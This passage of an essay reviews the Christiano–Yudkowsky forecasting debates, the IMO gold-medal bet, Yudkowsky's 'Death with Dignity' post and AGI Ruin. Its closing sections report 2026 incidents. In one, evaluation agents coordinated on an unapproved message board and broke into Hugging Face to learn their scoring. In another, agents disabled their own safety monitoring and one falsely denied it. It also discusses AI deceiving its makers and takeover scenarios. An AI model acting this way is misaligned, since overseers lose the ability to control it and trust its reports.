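One bit means that somebody who had trusted both men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano at first recommended that update, but he later moved the advice to a footnote and said it would be reasonable to update much less, since neither of them had thought very carefully about the question. The amounts differ because both men thought Christiano's prediction was likely to come true, so he deserved little credit if he was right.

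He also said in advance that a gold medal might move his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. He did not think the bet provided much evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because few people had invested in theorem-proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

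### July 2025 and July 2026

In 2024 a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal level. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal scores of 35 out of 42, with their systems solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. According to the announcement reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), OpenAI used a general-purpose language model, without tools or internet access, and kept to the contestants' time limits. Three former medallists graded its proofs, while the Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's. Shortly before the announcements, the chance of gold on a prediction market was about 40%.

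Christiano conceded. Yudkowsky had won the bit of credit at stake, although he too had probably thought a gold medal unlikely. Christiano had been right that AI would not solve the hardest problem, and he had said he would update less if AI won gold without solving it.

Before the contest, Christiano had explained his low odds in a long comment on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought he had overestimated how hard the tasks were because they came from a field he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the number he most disagreed with. But Christiano gave more weight to public progress in mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. That counts against him more than the medal does, because it covers four years of results rather than one contest.

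Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal was partly luck. The US team's coach, who rates Olympiad problems for difficulty, gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems that the systems solved, and 50, a level he calls "brutal", to the sixth. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI concluded that the systems had mainly become more reliable, because they wrote five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission per problem.

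Christiano had foreseen such luck, and thought an AI that could solve only certain kinds of problem might still win gold in 10–20% of years. He had expected this from a more traditional theorem prover, though, rather than a language model. Epoch AI's argument weakens the medal as evidence of a leap in ability, but it doesn't vindicate his forecast, which was supposed to allow for an easy paper in any of the four years.

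Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, or Xiaohongshu, solved all six problems, including the hardest, in July 2026. A system from Huawei also scored 100%, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Both results came after the bet's deadline.

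### Does Yudkowsky's view predict anything?

Christiano and Yudkowsky needed hours of discussion to find one bet, and people have disagreed since about whose fault that was. Christiano gave numbers almost whenever he was asked. In the Christiano and Yudkowsky log, for example, he put the chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024 at one in three. Yudkowsky said that the future was mostly not very predictable, and that whenever he tried to name an event, he was told that the present was too unlike the conditions Christiano had in mind.

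Yudkowsky named three things that he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion being spent on training one model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first two either. He was happy to bet on growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before the world ended.

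Critics concluded that Yudkowsky's theory did not constrain what he expected to see. His defenders answered that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. People could use physics to predict that a rocket would one day reach the Moon, but not what rockets would look like in five years. They also said he had been willing to bet against a whole set of precise predictions from Christiano, because somebody who finds the future less predictable should expect some of them to fail.

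The defence is coherent, and the Olympiad bet was a small example of how it could work. But physicists had tested their theory many times before anybody used it to plan a trip to the Moon. If Yudkowsky's theory makes the same predictions as everybody else's until shortly before the end, his successes in the meantime cannot justify near-certainty about the end, and he has to rely on the arguments alone.

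### The record from 2022 to 2026

The assumption that Christiano's argument depends on has held up well so far. The progress came from mainstream language models, and investment in them grew enormously. In July 2025 Willison (2025) quoted the writer Paul Kedrosky, who passed on an estimate that spending on AI data centres and equipment might reach about 2% of US GDP that year. Close rivals also tended to arrive together, as Google and OpenAI did in 2025 and the two Chinese companies did in 2026. This looks more like Christiano's crowded market than like a species with no competitors. But it is limited evidence for Christiano's view over Yudkowsky's, because by November 2021 Yudkowsky no longer expected a small group to overtake the big laboratories, though he still thought it possible.

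The speed of some gains fits Yudkowsky's view better. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's language models went from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. That December a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, far more than a line drawn from GPT-3 to GPT-4o would have predicted.

Yet a score can jump while the ability behind it grows steadily. If the questions on a hard exam are all about equally difficult, a student who improves a little every week may get nearly all of them wrong in March and most of them right in November. EfficientZero also looked like a huge leap until somebody worked out how much more training the older system would have needed. The jump on ARC-AGI-1 is good evidence that people can't easily forecast what AI will be able to do next, but without a similar comparison it is only weak evidence for a hard takeoff.

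The cheetah argument suggests a better test, which is how long AI is useful for research before it can take over. Yudkowsky said that if AI followed the human pattern exactly, the gap between building better robots and taking over the world might be an hour, though this was not his median estimate. AI laboratories already use their models for much of their own programming, and AI has not taken over, so at least the early part of Christiano's forecast has come true. But the process Yudkowsky described could also start slowly, with humans driving it, and these years would then look much the same.

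## The "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022

A month after MIRI released the last of the debates, Yudkowsky posted his conclusions on the forum LessWrong. He presented the post as an announcement that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death With Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should give up on survival as a goal and help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

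Yudkowsky began by writing that MIRI had not solved alignment "and at least knows that it didn't". He said Christiano's schemes were too complicated to work before DeepMind destroyed the world. He thought Olah's work on the insides of neural networks would at best let somebody at DeepMind give a very speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators.

Yudkowsky then described what would happen to such a warning. The managers ask what they should do about it, and the researcher admits that nobody knows, because seeing that a system may want to kill you doesn't tell you how to build one that won't. The managers decide to go ahead because they aren't certain the danger is real, competitors are close behind, and if the pessimists are right, nothing will help anyway. Soon the warning sign disappears. He added that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's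 AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

He was still glad that Olah and MIRI had tried. He thought it more dignified for humanity to die after somebody had warned the managers than without anyone noticing the danger. Before MIRI tried to solve alignment, nobody could have known that a serious effort wouldn't be enough.

### Dignity points

Yudkowsky measured dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that. In base 2, doubling the odds adds one bit:

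- Going from 0.1% to 0.2% improves the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, which is about one bit.
- Going from 33% to 50% improves the odds from about 1:2 to 1:1, which is also about one bit.

The first gain still matters to somebody who starts at 0.1% and wants to reach even odds, even though it adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the second adds 17. Reaching even odds from there takes ten bits, and the tenth adds about 17 points only because the other nine came before it. Yudkowsky joked about a project that "doubles humanity's chance of survival from 0% to 0%", where the zeros are small numbers rounded down. He did not say how small. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, told a reader that he would be shocked if Yudkowsky's figure were as low as one in a billion. He could imagine Yudkowsky believing one in 100,000, though his own estimate was much higher.

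Christiano disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked "most of the words", but he liked the unit. He thought it would help people with very different values of P(doom) (their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe) agree on how useful something is. Suppose he puts the risk at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%, and somebody solves a major theoretical problem. Christiano might lower his estimate to 10%, and Yudkowsky might lower his to 98%. Christiano sees a gain of ten percentage points and Yudkowsky a gain of one, but in log odds they see gains of 1.2 bits and 1.0 bits, which are nearly the same. Another commenter compared them to survivors of a plane crash who disagree about how far away the shore is but can agree on how far they have swum.

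When an imaginary questioner in the post suggests that dying with dignity means accepting death, Yudkowsky replies, "Don't be ridiculous", because acceptance would not improve the odds of survival. He did say he was working a little less hard. He had exhausted himself when survival seemed about 50% likely, the point at which a given gain in log odds changes the probability most.

### Plans that need a false assumption

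Much of the post is about how people should behave if they believe all this. They may be tempted to assume that a certain plan will work, reasoning that we are dead anyway if it fails. This sounds respectable in terms of expected value, since all the value lies in the worlds where the plan succeeds.

Yudkowsky answered that people never do this only once. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they assume it away, usually without keeping count. If somebody makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. That person is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist, and the work may be useless in the real one. He wrote that if gambling everything on an improbable assumption were ever justified, you would get to make exactly one.

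He also thought that plans in this field are less likely to work than they seem. He would give perhaps a 50% chance to a plan that looked certain to succeed, even to him, and no chance to one that looked 40% likely to. He offered no data for these estimates, only a comparison with rocket prototypes and computer security, where unexpected problems usually make things worse. The compounding argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on these estimates.

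As in the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky preferred to prepare in general for an unknown miracle rather than bet on a particular one. A desperate scheme also takes money and talent from everybody else.

### Lying and breaking the rules

Another temptation is to lie, either to keep people calm or to raise money by pretending there is more hope. Yudkowsky argued that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and good people can no longer coordinate. He added that if a real chance appeared, the liars would need help from the people they had deceived.

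He extended this to ethical rules in general, using the example of robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. Here he meant consequentialism in its ordinary ethical sense, the theory that actions are right or wrong because of their results. Some people immediately think of the chance of getting caught, the cost of insurance and what happens to a society where nobody trusts anybody. Others consider only the benefit to the poor and conclude that a consequentialist should rob banks. Yudkowsky told the second group to stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

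He described himself as "relatively safe" to be around at the end of the world, because he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would save everyone, and he knew that no such action would. This depends on his belief that nothing drastic would work, so the same reasoning offers less reassurance about someone who shares his fear but is more hopeful about drastic plans. He admitted that some of his fans might be less safe, and that he had failed to teach them.

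The comments showed that the worry was realistic. One reader argued that "a cornered rat should always fight" and proposed mass propaganda and a deliberate reversal of progress in computer chips. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work, and whether the world would survive even if the plan gained three to six more years. As he understood it, "you do the bad thing", and then almost certainly everybody dies anyway, even if the plan works. When the reader suggested making humans more intelligent instead, Yudkowsky said there probably wasn't time but that he favoured starting.

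### What was a joke

At the end of the post, the imaginary questioner notices the date and asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters became that desperate. He then tells the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true. Many readers could not tell what he believed. One commenter said that if Yudkowsky really thought things were this bad, his answer was a lie. Yudkowsky replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that 1 April is an unusually good day for saying false things without being a liar.

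Bensinger settled the matter in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. The title and the last answer were jokes, he wrote, and the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views. He went through what people might take the "new strategy" to mean:

- MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on decisions, mostly think success is very unlikely and will act accordingly. This is true.
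- Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success below about 5%. This is false.
- Researchers at MIRI must think in terms of "death with dignity". This is false.
- MIRI has given up on reducing the risk. This is false.
- MIRI will stay pessimistic even if things improve. This is false.

The leaders' pessimism wasn't new either. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares gave humanity a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico where he found some important people cooperative and well informed, but then it fell again.

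Bensinger relied on a survey from the previous year for the range of opinion inside MIRI. He had asked about 117 people how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" (Bensinger 2021, *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*). The five respondents from MIRI answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The odds of a good outcome were about 25 times higher in the most hopeful of these answers than in the least hopeful.

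These numbers also cover futures in which everyone survives but things go far worse than they might have, so they are not quite probabilities of extinction. Only five of the 17 people at MIRI who received the survey replied, and their answers may not represent the rest. But the answers do show that not everyone at MIRI shared Yudkowsky's near-certainty. They also show how unusual MIRI was, since the median answer among all 44 respondents was 30%.

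Bensinger later called the title a mistake and said he had complained about it before publication. He also regretted the line about a preview, because it was too easy to believe.

### "Play to your outs"

A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the slogan with an expletive and said that on an emotional level it was "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU wanted to fight for a wonderful future and doubted that anyone would fight as hard for dignity. Bensinger thought both attitudes were risky, since people who refuse to accept bad odds can lose sight of reality and those who accept them can lose motivation. He advised readers to try both and keep whichever worked.

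The evidence on how the post affected readers' motivation is anecdotal and mixed. One reader said they had gone out drinking because of the post, and others said they had decided to work on alignment because of it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later said that newcomers to the field cited the post to him more often than any other.

Ladish accepted the strategy in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* but wanted a better name for it. Dying with dignity reminded him of terminally ill patients who choose to stop fighting. His alternative came from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly works out which cards, called "outs", could still win the game and plays as if one of them will come, however unlikely that is. The player is realistic about the odds but keeps trying until the game is over.

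This sounds a lot like the reasoning Yudkowsky had warned against. Ladish distinguished an assumption that is merely comfortable from a condition that any successful plan would need. If survival requires several things to go right, it makes sense to work on one of them without knowing whether the others will. The distinction is sound, although someone desperate enough may confuse the two.

Joe Collman objected in the comments on *Don't die with dignity* that nobody knows all of humanity's outs the way a *Magic* player knows the deck, so somebody who takes a drastic step to preserve one out may destroy others without noticing. Ladish himself said that he didn't currently know of any outs. Another commenter defended "dignity" because people can often tell which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to have a 0% chance of success. They compared this to tidying a program without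 knowing where its bugs are. Ladish's phrase is probably better for keeping people at work, but this is a good reason to prefer Yudkowsky's for choosing between plans.

### Is it rational to maximise log odds?

A more technical objection was that dignity points give inconsistent advice. In standard decision theory, a 50% chance of a 1% chance of survival is simply a 0.5% chance of survival, and a rational agent treats the two alike. An agent that maximises its average log odds does not. Suppose it must choose between these options:

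| Option | Average chance of survival | Average log odds |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance that survival is 0.1% likely or 1% likely | 0.55% | about −8.3 bits |
| Survival is certainly 0.5% likely | 0.50% | about −7.6 bits |

The first option saves the world more often, but the second scores better. The agent would also avoid information. Before the agent learns which of the first option's two cases is real, its chance of survival is 0.55%, which scores about −7.5 bits. Finding out would lower its expected score to −8.3 bits, even though learning this would not kill anyone.

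Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short term and that in the long term "you play for absolute probabilities". He compared this to gambling. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should refuse a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of bankruptcy, even though their average winnings would be positive. It is better to risk part of the money each time and let the gains build up. Similarly, while survival is very unlikely and people expect to need many separate improvements, they should look for ones that add up.

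This answers the objection, but it also makes the dignity point a rule of thumb rather than a goal. When a single decision will determine whether humanity survives, and no further improvements are possible, the right choice is the option with the higher probability of survival. The commenter accepted that log odds could be a useful heuristic but still saw a puzzle, because someone who confidently expects to gain many bits later should already be more optimistic today.

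### *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply

The April post contained almost no argument that alignment would fail. One commenter voted for it mainly because they had read a private draft of the arguments, and thought the post would deserve the vote even if it were only 5% as good. Yudkowsky published those arguments in June 2022 as *AGI Ruin*, which he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

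Many of the points were familiar from his debates with Ngo and Shah, but he was clearer about how little he was asking for. He would accept any method that gave a powerful AI less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also said the problem was solvable in principle, because people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expected the textbook to be full of simple tricks that work, like the one-line function max(x, 0), which replaced a more complicated and fragile function in neural networks after decades of research. Humanity would have to succeed without the textbook, on the first try and before less careful builders caught up. He thought either the single try or the time limit would be a terrible threat on its own.

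He gave a new argument that experiments on weak systems would miss problems. At some level of ability, an AI may start to behave well just to deceive its makers. If about half of the problems that a superintelligence would have appear before this one, the rest appear only after the AI has begun to hide things. The figure of half is arbitrary, as he more or less admitted, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact fraction.

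Christiano published a reply later that month. He agreed that AI might well take control away from humanity for good, and that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought they could still learn a great deal from earlier failures. He expected AI to speed up research enormously before it could build nanotechnology and overpower everyone. He thought the idea of a single pivotal act was misguided, and that aligned AI could instead reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. He also thought Yudkowsky's conclusions were far more confident than his arguments justified. A later essay, *Success without dignity*, makes the related argument that aligned AI of roughly human level would transform the world so much that almost any outcome would be possible.

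### Did anybody listen?

In the April post Yudkowsky predicted that "nobody's going to listen" to the people who understood the danger. A much more public warning than the one in his story came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had been using an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly, it seems, to find out how the evaluation was scored.

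Many people listened, including some heads of laboratories. That same month more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would let the government block risky training and would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

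Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once they have adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026).

The laboratories have done much less than this. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude took unintended actions on real websites, as it explained in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). But it released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in the same month as Amodei's proposal. The proposals by Amodei, Altman and Brockman have not been carried out. In November OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety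 and Security, but it sets no common limits on risk, and Meta, which owns the Facebook laboratory in Yudkowsky's example, did not sign.

Yudkowsky was wrong that nobody would listen, but he had also said that listening would not be enough while a competitor could carry on. Amodei's laws would address that problem within the United States, since they would bind every leading American laboratory, but they would not bind foreign ones.

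Yudkowsky's story about the managers also has a partial parallel. ABC News (October 2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The parallel is only partial because OpenAI published what had happened, whereas in Yudkowsky's story the warning sign quietly disappears at this point.
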